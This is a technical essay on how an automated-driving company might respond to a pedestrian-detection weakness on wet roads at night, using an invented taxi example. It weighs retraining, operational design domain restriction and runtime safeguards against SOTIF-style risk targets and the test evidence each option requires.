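# Choosing between retraining, operational design domain restriction and runtime safeguards for a weak slice

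## The decision that follows when a weak slice is found

Automated cars use learned perception systems to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. These systems turn sensor data into a list of surrounding objects, using parameters fitted to labelled examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a system can find nearly every pedestrian in ordinary conditions but miss a large share of them in one particular condition. A weak slice is a describable subset of inputs on which a model's error rate is clearly higher than its average. When engineers find one, they have to choose between improving the model, keeping the vehicle out of the affected condition, and adding safeguards that act while it drives.

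Suppose a driverless taxi finds pedestrians with a camera-based detector that does well overall in the company's tests but misses far more people on wet roads at night. Water on the asphalt reflects headlight beams forward, away from the car, and mirrors street lamps and brake lights, so a person in dark clothes stands against a dark surface streaked with bright shapes. The taxi and all its numbers are invented, and the numbers serve only to compare the options on one case.

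### How a good average hides a bad subset

A detector of this kind takes a camera frame and returns boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. Training adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce the total error over all training images. A condition that appears in few images adds little to that total, so training does little to correct mistakes there. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common on real streets, but for Koopman the frequency that matters is the one in the training data.

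Testing can hide the weakness by the same arithmetic. If a slice makes up a share q of the test cases, then

average error = q × (error in the slice) + (1 − q) × (error elsewhere).

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) tagged 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and found that only two (0.2%) were taken at night. If pedestrians were spread evenly over the frames, failing on every night case would raise a detector's average error by at most 0.2 percentage points. Although Hüger had given night the second-highest weight among six risk conditions, a random audit sample of 200 frames contained no night frames, and a sample chosen by risk could contain at most two. Two frames are too few to show whether a detector is weak at night.

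Where the test data do cover the condition, the gap can be large. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and then ran them, without retraining, on a second dataset with fog, rain, snow and night. They used mAP50, a score that rewards finding objects, penalises false boxes and accepts a box only if it overlaps the true one well enough. The score for people fell by 35–49% at night and by 21–27% in rain, and the score for cars fell by 22–34% at night. Different cameras and roads in the second dataset may explain part of the drop, but they cannot explain most of it, because in fog the score averaged over all object types fell by at most 3%. These results make the taxi's weakness plausible but do not measure it, because the study did not test wet roads at night separately and a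 commercial fleet would have at least some night images in its training data.

Cars on sale have shown the same pattern. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American safety research institute IIHS, reports that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. IIHS also drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy in the dark, with and without added road lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. So a system may be weak on a slice that a competitor's system handles well.

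It can also change with time. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in closed-course tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The new tests included only four vehicles, and results with high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (October 2026) reports a similar finding from the German motoring club ADAC, that emergency braking systems often detected children in reflective clothing at night too late or not at all.

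### The slice, the trigger and the shortcoming behind them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual formal definition. Let ℓ(u) be the error on a test case u, and S a subset of the cases. S is an error slice if

E[ℓ(u) | u ∈ S] − E[ℓ(u)] > τ,

that is, if the average error inside S exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold τ.

The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy, because a slice made up of all the failures would satisfy it. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that such a slice would add nothing to the existing list of failures. The subset needs a description that holds for untested cases. In one pedestrian detector with an average error of about 6%, they found an error of 22% among people who were partly hidden but not blurred.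 The dataset recorded who was hidden, but a labelling model supplied the "not blurred" tag, which was right only about half the time in a spot check on this dataset. The researchers corrected the error rate for such mistakes, but "partly hidden" remains the more reliable part of the description.

The other worry is chance, since a high error rate in a subgroup can come from sloppy grouping. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check whether errors become more likely the more strongly a case fits the subgroup's description. For the taxi, we would expect more misses on a soaked road than on a damp one.

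ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, defines two further terms. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in specification or performance, rather than a broken part, that a triggering condition exposes.

In the taxi example, the weak slice is the set of all encounters in the test records tagged "pedestrian, wet road, night", which has a high share of misses. The triggering condition occurs on the street one evening, when reflections on a wet crossing surround a pedestrian and the taxi fails to brake. The functional insufficiency is a limitation of the product, whose detector cannot tell a dark figure from such reflections.

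A weak slice, the insufficiency behind it and the harm it can cause don't always appear together. If a taxi's detector misses pedestrians on wet roads at night, that insufficiency does no harm during a dry summer. If nobody tagged the road surface in the test data, the misses look scattered and no slice appears in the records. A slice can also be weak without much danger, for instance if most of the missed pedestrians stood behind a fence. The insufficiency may even be in the requirements rather than the detector. If they never mentioned wet roads at night, the detector can meet every requirement and the taxi can still be unsafe.

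Intuition is a poor guide to which conditions act as triggers. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, illustrates the terms with a camera system that stops detecting objects in heavy fog. An engineer ranking the conditions without test data would probably have put fog near the top, yet it was the only condition that barely affected the detectors of Mahin and colleagues. Their fog may have been thinner than the fog in TNO's example.

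### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to operate, typically certain roads, speeds, areas, hours and weather. Developers declare the ODD based on what they intend the system to handle, and it can turn out to include conditions the system does not handle well.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues explain that a self-driving car with a human driver on call does not operate outside its operational design domain and prompts the driver to take over. The taxi has no human driver, so its company must either keep it from meeting excluded conditions or give it a safe way to deal with them on its own.

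Gannamaneni and colleagues search for slices along the same dimensions that safety experts use to write an ODD. From a result such as "wet road, night", one team can see which images to collect and another can see which line of the ODD to reconsider. As Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, the search finds only weaknesses that the ODD has terms for. Suppose the taxi's ODD mentions rain but not the state of the road surface. Roads stay wet after the rain stops, so a weakness on wet roads would show up as a smaller effect of rain, and a rule against driving in rain would miss part of it. Koopman gives a similar example of a gap in training data, in which a model trained on dry days and wet days may arbitrarily treat a damp road after rain as either.

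An ODD restriction cannot exclude some slices, because the operator cannot tell before a trip whether they will occur. An operator can know in advance that the roads are wet and it is dark, but not what pedestrians will be wearing.

### Harm without any broken part

ISO 26262, the main standard in traditional vehicle safety engineering, addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It is based on the assumption that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. On the wet crossing, the taxi hits someone even though the camera delivers its image, the computer runs the detector without a fault, and the brakes are in order.

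ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the full name of ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm. It defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Examples include a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly and its lack of robustness to changing conditions, which ISO describes as particularly relevant to machine learning. ISO acknowledges that such a blind spot could be considered a design fault under the older standard, ISO 26262, but separates the two because they call for different measures. ISO 21448 therefore excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, along with cyberattacks and deliberate abuse by users.

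The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the resulting areas as follows; the examples come from the taxi.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A crossing on a dry road by day, tested and handled |
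| 2 | Known, hazardous | A crossing on a wet road at night, after the company has found the slice |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The same crossing before anyone had looked at that subset |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A situation nobody has listed that the taxi would handle anyway |

The aim is to shrink both area 2, the known hazards, and area 3, the unknown ones. Developers test and search for unknown hazards. For known hazards, van der Ploeg and colleagues describe evaluating whether the risk is acceptable and, if it is not, changing the function to make it so. Finding the weak slice moves wet night crossings from area 3 to area 2. The street is no more dangerous than before, but the company can no longer respond to the problem by searching more.

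### What the company can do

Before choosing a remedy, the engineers need to establish that the condition defining the slice causes the failures, because a slice found in test data shows only a correlation. The wet night images might all come from one car with a smeared lens, or from a district where people step out between parked vans. A controlled comparison can show whether the condition is the cause. IIHS kept the dummy, its path and the approach speed the same and varied clothing and lighting, which tied the failures of the Honda and the Mazda to the reflective strips, although the institute could not explain why the strips had that effect. Such a result is enough for the decision because it shows that changing the condition changes the outcome. We assume here that the taxi company has staged the same crossings dry and wet, and that the gap remained.

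Continuing to operate the taxi unchanged is then also a decision, and it may be the right one, depending on how often the taxi meets the condition and how much risk its acceptance criterion allows. Koopman argues that rarity alone does not justify it, because a rare event with severe consequences still needs handling, and a near miss that harms nobody is still a safety problem.

If the company does act, it has five options:

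- It can improve the model, usually by retraining it on more examples of the weak condition.
- It can restrict the ODD, so that the taxi does not drive on wet roads at night, either for good or until a better remedy is ready.
- It can add redundant sensing, a second sensor or processing channel that can detect the pedestrian when the camera channel does not.
- It can add a perception monitor, a function that estimates during the drive whether the perception output can be trusted now.
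- It can use a fallback, which means that the taxi slows down, hands over to a person or stops when it cannot continue normally.

A better model or a second sensor lets the taxi detect people it used to miss. Restricting the ODD and adding a fallback both leave the detector as weak as it was. The restriction changes when the taxi operates, and the fallback changes how it drives once there is reason for doubt. ISO makes similar distinctions, with separate headings for system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority.

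The perception monitor belongs with the measures that change how the system is used, but it reduces risk only if something, normally a fallback, acts on its estimate in time. An ODD restriction also depends on a monitor. To stay off wet roads at night, the taxi needs to detect that the road is wet. A separate function, the ODD monitor, does this by checking whether current conditions lie inside the ODD. The two monitors can give different results. For example, if the lens is smeared on a dry, well-lit street, a working perception monitor should raise an alarm even though the ODD monitor would detect no problem.

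## How much risk one slice carries and when it is too much

The taxi company knows that wet roads at night cause its detector's extra misses. To decide whether and how to address them, the company has to estimate how much harm the slice causes and compare that with the harm it will accept. ISO (2022) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that this definition covers only harm to people, so a dented bumper does not count.

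### The risk formula and the baseline

For one slice, the probability of harm is a product of three factors:

collisions per million km = exposure × miss rate × probability that a miss ends in a collision.

Exposure is the number of times the taxi meets a pedestrian in the condition. The miss rate is the share of those encounters in which perception does not detect the person in time. Most misses end without a collision, for example because the pedestrian steps back. Severity is reported separately from the product, because a single figure would hide the difference between many bruises and a few deaths.

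| Per million km | Wet road at night | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian encounters | 200 | 9,800 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Misses | 10 | 9.8 |

The slice makes up 2% of the encounters but produces half of the misses, while the overall miss rate is just under 0.2%. One miss in 100 ends in a collision, so the slice causes 0.1 collisions per million km. The company's target for the slice is 0.02 collisions per million km, so the collision rate needs to fall by a factor of five.

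The calculation also works backwards. If one miss in 100 ends in a collision, a target of 0.02 collisions allows two misses, and two misses in 200 encounters is a miss rate of 1%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure from an annex of ISO 21448. Engineers divide the accepted rate of harm by the probabilities that link a hazardous behaviour to harm to get an accepted rate for the behaviour. They can then split that rate into the frequency of the trigger and the probability of failure once the trigger is present. A target for misses is useful because the taxi has a hundred misses for every collision, so its engineers can measure the miss rate far sooner than the collision rate.

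ISO uses slightly different terms. It calls the frequency of the triggering condition "occurrence" and reserves "exposure" for circumstances in which the hazard can do harm. An encounter with a pedestrian on a wet road at night combines the two.

The options act on different factors. In each row below, one factor changes just enough to meet the target and the others stay at the baseline.

| Option | Factor it changes | Value that meets the target | Collision risk in each remaining encounter |
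|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Misses the target | 1 in 2,000 |
| Improve the model | Miss rate | 1% instead of 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Restrict the ODD | Exposure | 40 encounters instead of 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Add redundant sensing | Miss rate of all channels together | 1% instead of 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Add a perception monitor with a fallback | Probability that a miss ends in a collision | 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

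An option can change more than one factor. A fallback that slows the taxi also reduces severity, because halving the impact speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter.

### Where the target comes from

The taxi's target is invented, but a real company has to justify its acceptance criterion. In the standard's 2019 edition, ISO/PAS 21448, ISO suggests starting from accident statistics or from the performance of similar systems already on the road. It also names two general principles. Under GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", a new system may not be significantly riskier than comparable existing ones. Under ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", a company weighs the remaining risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. Betschinske and colleagues add the positive risk balance. In their example, an emergency braking system must not cause more rear-end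 collisions than it could prevent.

None of these principles directly gives a figure for one slice. Putze and colleagues note that several triggering conditions can lead to the same harm, so an assessment has to add up their contributions, which ISO's worked example does not do. If the taxi had ten weak slices, each at a target of 0.02 collisions per million km, together they could cause 0.2, twice what wet nights cause now. The company's 0.02 is therefore this slice's share of the total collision rate the company accepts.

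A budget also permits trade-offs. Under GAMAB, ISO allows the risk from one hazard to rise if reductions elsewhere compensate for it. By that reasoning alone, the company could offset poor detection on wet nights with excellent detection by day.

### The two-part acceptance test

The 2019 edition of ISO's guidance limits such offsetting. A system's response to a triggering event (the older term for a triggering condition) is acceptable without further improvement if the probability that the system causes a hazardous event is below the target and there is "no systematically unacceptable scenario in relation to a specific vehicle". ISO explains that an event can be very rare across a fleet and still be unacceptable if a particular vehicle behaviour makes it likely. Its example is a structure that always causes an emergency braking system to brake too hard.

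The 2022 edition keeps both requirements but changes the wording. As Putze and colleagues quote it, the residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and there must be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second requirement now refers to the people in danger, whereas the older text referred to the vehicle. It covers only known scenarios, which now include the taxi's wet night crossings. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, so the second requirement calls for a judgement that calculation cannot replace.

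A rare slice can meet the target and still put individual pedestrians at too much risk. Suppose the company moves the taxi to a dry city, where it meets only 20 pedestrians per million km on wet roads at night. The slice then causes 20 × 5% × 1/100 = 0.01 collisions per million km, half the target. But the encounters are rarer, not safer. A pedestrian on a wet crossing at night still faces a collision risk of 1 in 2,000 per encounter, compared with 1 in 100,000 elsewhere. Someone who works late and has ten such encounters a year runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 200.

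The contrast is sharper if the weakness is confined to one place. Suppose the reflection of a street lamp hides every pedestrian at a single crossing on wet nights, and the taxi has one such encounter per million km. The result is again 0.01 collisions, although the taxi detects none of the pedestrians who cross there on those nights. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk a system poses to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario. The target limits macroscopic risk, while the rule about specific road users concerns microscopic risk.

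ISO does accept rarity as sufficient reason in one example. A radar-based emergency braking system reacted to manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans as if they were obstacles. Its engineers limited the duration or strength of the braking and removed every known false trigger except a moving beverage can. ISO accepts this remaining trigger because a moving can is very unlikely to appear in front of the car. It gives no other reason, but two differences from the wet crossing seem important. The limit on braking reduces the possible harm, and a stray can does not repeatedly endanger the same group of people.

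The rule about specific road users also distinguishes between options that look equal when judged only by the target. If the taxi avoids wet roads at night only in the busiest districts and cuts its encounters from 200 to 40, it meets the target, but each of the remaining 40 pedestrians is in as much danger as before. Avoiding wet roads at night everywhere would remove the problem. Improving the detector to a miss rate of 1% would reduce the risk for everyone in the slice, though their risk would still be ten times the risk elsewhere.

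### Equal miss rates, unequal risks

The same miss rate can be tolerable in one condition and dangerous in another. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated how large the difference can be. They divided driving into eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between states. They then assumed that perception misses a hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, either in one of the four braking states or in all four, and computed the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, roughly a year of uninterrupted driving.

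When the probability of a perception failure was 1 in 1,000 in all four states, the chance of a serious accident over that time was 0.1% and the chance of a minor one was 0.12%. At 1 in 10,000, both chances were about a tenth as large. When perception failed in only one state, fast driving between intersections produced the most serious accidents, followed by fast driving through intersections. At low speed, driving through intersections produced more serious accidents than driving between them. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should improve perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving through them, and last for slow driving between them.

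Exposure probably explains much of this ranking. In the recordings, fast-moving cars started braking 2,870 times between intersections but only twice inside them, although cars could also come to be braking at high speed inside an intersection in other ways.

The ranking does not carry over directly to the taxi. The model covers collisions between cars and counts every accident below 54 km/h as minor, but a car below that speed can kill a pedestrian. The miss probabilities are also assumptions, which Popov and colleagues call optimistic. The taxi's risk formula for the slice counts only collisions that follow a miss, so it leaves out cases in which the taxi detects the pedestrian but responds wrongly. When Popov and colleagues assumed perfect perception and let the driving policy, the part that decides how to respond, fail at a small rate, the chance of a serious accident reached 1.2%.

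Failures are also more severe in some conditions than in others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then under each of eight disturbances, including noise, darkening and artificial fog, for a total of 15,968 disturbed runs.

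For each driving task, they measured when failure began and how severe it was. The onset was the highest noise level at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images. For severity, they used the runs in which the disturbance changed the model's explanation, because the path deviated about five times as much in those runs. They sorted the deviations into six bands and calculated the share in the two worst. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

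| Driving task | Highest tolerated noise level | Severe deviations among runs with a changed explanation | Severe deviations among all disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Intersections | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Stop signals | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |

The onset for stop signals appears to come at a higher noise level than for lane keeping, but judging by onset alone could understate their risk. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a traffic light stays visible through heavy noise, but that driving on instead of stopping changes the whole path, while lane-keeping errors are mostly small drifts. The difference in onset is uncertain, because stop signals reached the higher noise level in only 56% of the samples when they repeatedly resampled the clips. Path deviation is a proxy for severity, and the data do not show which deviations would have caused a crash. The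 15% limit is arbitrary, and the results come from one model and one dataset.

Still, the taxi company could usefully describe its slice both by how wet and dark it must be before misses increase and by how fast the taxi is going when they happen. A miss rate does not distinguish ten misses at walking pace in a car park from ten at 50 km/h on a main road.

### When exposure and severity are guesses

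One objection is that nobody has good numbers for rare conditions. Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's worked example for treating the probabilities between hazard and harm as "known from field data", although these depend on the system. For example, a taxi company that sends more cars to the theatre district when it rains raises its own exposure. The probabilities also have to fit the circumstances. If the taxi's 1 in 100 came from misses in all weathers, it would probably understate the danger in this slice, because braking distances are longer on wet roads. Some assessments contain no measured frequencies. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), for example, rates the severity, exposure and controllability of five weaknesses of perception networks by category.

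A rough estimate can still be enough for a decision. Suppose each of the taxi's three factors could be half or twice its stated value. The slice then causes between 0.0125 and 0.8 collisions per million km. If two of the factors are half their stated values, the rate is 0.025, which is still above the target. The slice meets the target only if all three are half their stated values.

Popov and colleagues use the same approach for rates they could not measure. They vary a parameter over a plausible range and see whether the accident probability changes much. If it does, they look for the parameter value beyond which the risk becomes unacceptable. In their model, the delay before the car notices an overlooked hazard made little difference, so developers would not need to measure it precisely.

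Conservative bounds offer more protection, and Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO combines them. If exposure and miss rate are each below their upper bounds with 97.5% confidence, their product is below the product of the bounds with at least 95% confidence. For comparisons with human drivers, ISO suggests basing the benchmark on the highest estimate of distance driven and the lowest estimate of crashes, which sets the strictest standard the statistics support.

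*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. The method represents an unknown miss rate as a range of possible values, each with a probability. In a simplified example, a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians gets an expected miss rate of 1 in 1,002 instead of zero, and a sensor that missed two gets 3 in 1,002. The formula is (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). Having no misses in 20 recorded encounters is therefore weak evidence that a slice is safe, because the formula still gives an expected miss rate of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, nearly as high as the miss rate in the taxi's known weak slice.

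However, with all three factors at the upper end of their ranges, the taxi would need a fortyfold reduction instead of a fivefold one. A company that treated every rare condition this way would reject many that its detector handles well. It makes more sense to use the ranges to decide what to measure next. For the taxi, that is probably the chance that a miss ends in a collision. Trip logs and weather records can supply the exposure, and staged crossings with dummies can supply the miss rate, but real collisions are too rare to count and too dangerous to stage with people. Werling and colleagues estimate residual risk by simulating many random variants of a hazardous scenario and checking which inputs affect the result most.

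Uncertainty about exposure also matters less for the rule about specific road users, because the risk to one pedestrian in one encounter is the miss rate times the chance that a miss ends in a collision, regardless of exposure. The company can know that its taxis miss pedestrians fifty times as often on wet roads at night as elsewhere, even if it doesn't know how often they drive in those conditions.

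## Improving the model

Improving the model means changing the detector without changing the taxi's sensors or ODD. The engineers can collect more images of pedestrians on wet roads at night, correct the labels on existing images, or give errors in the slice more weight during training. They can also change the network's architecture. The easiest change is to leave the network as it is and lower the confidence threshold, the score above which the taxi treats a box as a real object.

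A lower threshold recovers people whom the detector found but scored too low, but it also produces more false boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set a separate threshold for each kind of weather so that an unchanged camera detector would miss at most 20% of objects. The detector stayed within that limit but produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the conditions. The taxi's target allows only 1% misses, and a car that brakes for dozens of pedestrians who aren't there cannot drive. A large gain therefore has to come from a detector that better distinguishes people from reflections.

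Retraining can provide that gain only if the camera images contain enough information to find the pedestrians and the failures come from the data or the training. The company must also be able to show the improvement on the slice, keep other slices from getting worse, and wait for the retrained model.

### Learnable and sensor-limited weaknesses

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces a model's insufficiencies to limitations in its training data or its architecture. Both kinds of weakness are learnable, because a better detector could find the pedestrians in the same images. A weakness is sensor-limited if no detector could find them because the camera recorded too little difference between them and the background.

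One way to tell them apart is to have people mark the pedestrians in images where the detector failed. They should work from the raw sensor data, because converting it to an ordinary picture discards information, as *Dark-ISP* (2025) points out. According to *ILLRAW* (2026), raw values from dark scenes often fall within a narrow range, so labellers would need to stretch the contrast to see anything. If a person is visible in the raw data but not in the processed picture, the engineers can keep the camera and feed its raw data to the detector.

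Labellers should also see only the frames recorded before it was too late to brake. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt, assuming the wet surface is fairly slippery. On such a road, a pedestrian who becomes visible at 40 metres counts as a miss because the car cannot stop in time.

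Human labels are least reliable in the conditions that matter here. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) lists distance, poor lighting and crowds as common reasons annotators disagree about pedestrians. Staged crossings avoid this problem because the company knows where the dummy stood and can check the labellers' answers. Even if the labellers miss the dummy, the data may still contain enough information to detect it, because a network may pick up differences too faint for the eye.

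Engineers can also train the detector on a quarter, half and all of their images from the slice and plot the miss rate against the number of images. If the miss rate is still falling when all the images are used, more data should help. If it has levelled off, more images of the same kind will not help much, although the cause may be the architecture or the labels rather than the camera.

A successful retraining can mask a sensor limit, as an experiment with fog shows. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained two detectors to find drones in the sky, one on clear images only and the other on equal numbers of clear and foggy images. The foggy images were divided evenly among ten densities of synthetic fog. The scores below use a stricter version of mAP50 that also rewards accurate boxes,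 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Fog density | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 (thinnest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 (thickest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Retraining helped at every fog density, but the second detector still failed in the thickest fog. An engineer looking only at the average gain would miss this. The detector had about as many training examples of the thickest fog as of the thinnest, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failure. The more likely reason is that thick fog removes most of the contrast between the drone and the sky.

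Poor results at night can come from gaps in the training data rather than from darkness. In *Frequency-Guided Fusion For RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (2026), researchers trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene from ordinary and thermal images, and found guardrails nearly impossible for the networks to learn. Only 66 of the 1,568 training images contained a guardrail, and 97% of the training guardrails appeared in daytime, while all the guardrails in the test images appeared at night. The weakness probably lies in the data, because the networks scored higher at night than by day overall. The researchers leave the remedy, more night examples, to future work.

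If a different detector succeeds on the same images, the images must contain the information needed for detection. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) ran three models on images from 25 combinations of road, weather and light. On foggy highways, YOLOv8, a small and fast model, scored 17%, while SAM3, a large general-purpose vision model, scored 56%. SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, but its result shows that a model can learn to overcome YOLOv8's weakness.

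All three models had their lowest or nearly their lowest scores on unlit highways, between 13% and 27%. Gohari and colleagues blame motion blur and lost contrast, and conclude that cameras alone fail in such conditions. Their test only partly supports this. It includes only objects that human annotators could identify in the camera images, so missing information cannot fully explain the low scores. But the test also omits any car that was not visible in the images, so the camera may perform worse in practice than the scores suggest.

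A comparison with another type of sensor can reveal those absent objects. A thermal camera, for example, picks up body heat and does not need street lighting. For a fair comparison, the taxi company should train the best detector it can on ordinary images alone and look at the people whom only the thermal system finds. Removing the thermal image from a detector built for paired ordinary and thermal images could be unfair, because most such detectors rely on the thermal image and may never have learned to use the ordinary one. In *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* (2025), two such detectors found no pedestrians in an example scene when they received only the ordinary image.

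The thermal camera can also be used for training and then removed from the car. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) describes using thermal images to label dark camera images automatically. This adds labels for people whom human labellers would overlook. But if the camera image contains no trace of a person, the label can only train the detector to predict people without evidence.

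### Gains on the slice and losses elsewhere

Suppose these tests show that the taxi's camera recorded most, but not all, of the missed pedestrians. The company retrains the detector and cuts the miss rate in the slice from 5% to 2%. Misses fall from 10 to 4 per million km, and collisions fall from 0.1 to 0.04 per million km, which is still twice the target.

Published gains can be larger than that, but they often come from weaker starting points. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3 to label about 155,000 images from their own drives, then trained YOLOv8 further on them. Its average score rose from 34% to 50%, and its score on foggy highways rose by 29 percentage points. However, the original YOLOv8 had been trained on general photographs rather than driving data, so part of the gain came from learning ordinary street scenes. The test images also came from the same drives as the training images,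 with frames only half a second apart, so many of them probably had near-duplicates in the training set. A team that already trains its model on its own fleet's recordings should expect a smaller gain.

One round of retraining may not remove the weakness, even if engineers can generate unlimited hard examples. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a method that alters the movements of surrounding vehicles in simulation until the automated car does badly. These changes increased collisions by 376%. After retraining on the original data plus these cases, collisions fell but still occurred in 17.7% of the cases. The scenarios were far harsher than normal driving, and Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds would help.

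Retraining can also make a detector worse in conditions it used to handle. In the drone study, fog training lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1%. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute this mainly to false alarms, but the share of drones missed in clear weather also rose, from 8.1% to 10.4%. They cite a similar loss of 8.2% from an experiment by Mai and colleagues with a detector for cars that combined a camera with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor.

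For the taxi, even a tiny rise in the miss rate in other conditions matters because most pedestrian encounters happen there. Retraining prevents six misses per million km on wet roads at night. If the miss rate in the other 9,800 encounters rose from 0.1% to 0.16%, that would add about six misses, and the company would have moved the risk without reducing it. A relative rise as large as the one in the drone study would cancel nearly half the gain. The company can check for such a rise by running the old and new detectors on the same recordings.

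### Showing a miss rate of 1%

Suppose the engineers try again and believe that the new version meets the target of 1%. They need evidence from the slice itself. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of getting through n independent encounters without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. The company can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence once that probability is no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

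It therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. At 200 encounters per million km, collecting them takes about 1.5 million km of ordinary driving. If the company plans in advance to allow one miss, it needs 473 encounters, or 2.4 million km.

A detector that only just meets the target, with a true miss rate of 1%, has only a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A detector with a miss rate of 0.23% has an even chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector needs a miss rate of about 0.035%, far below the target. The version with a miss rate of 2% would pass about once in 400 attempts.

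The encounters must also be independent. Thirty frames of one pedestrian count as one encounter, and ten people crossing together under the same lamp count as little more than one. Burton adds that test cases must represent the conditions of use, because a learned model's failures are not spread evenly over its inputs. If all 299 pedestrians wore light coats, the result would be weak evidence of how the model performs on people in dark ones.

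The company can test each new version by replaying recorded encounters instead of driving the distance again, as long as the detector uses the same camera. But once engineers have studied the misses in a set of recordings and trained against them, those recordings are no longer independent evidence. Each serious attempt to improve the model therefore has to be tested on encounters that the team has set aside.

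How long this takes depends on the size of the fleet. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reported in October 2025 that the robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. A fleet of that size would cover 1.5 million km in half a week, although it might take months to get enough rain. A fleet driving 20,000 km a day would need 75 days. If the company kept the original detector on the road while it collected the data, it would expect 0.15 collisions in the slice over the 1.5 million km, compared with 0.03 at the target rate.

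### Test tracks and simulation

A team could stage the encounters instead. With a sprinkler, a row of lamps and a moving dummy, a team that managed ten runs an hour could complete 299 in about 30 hours. The arithmetic is the same, but repeating one crossing 299 times shows only how the detector handles that crossing. To learn how it performs on real streets, the team has to vary clothing, lamps, road surface, distance and speed in roughly the proportions that the taxi meets.

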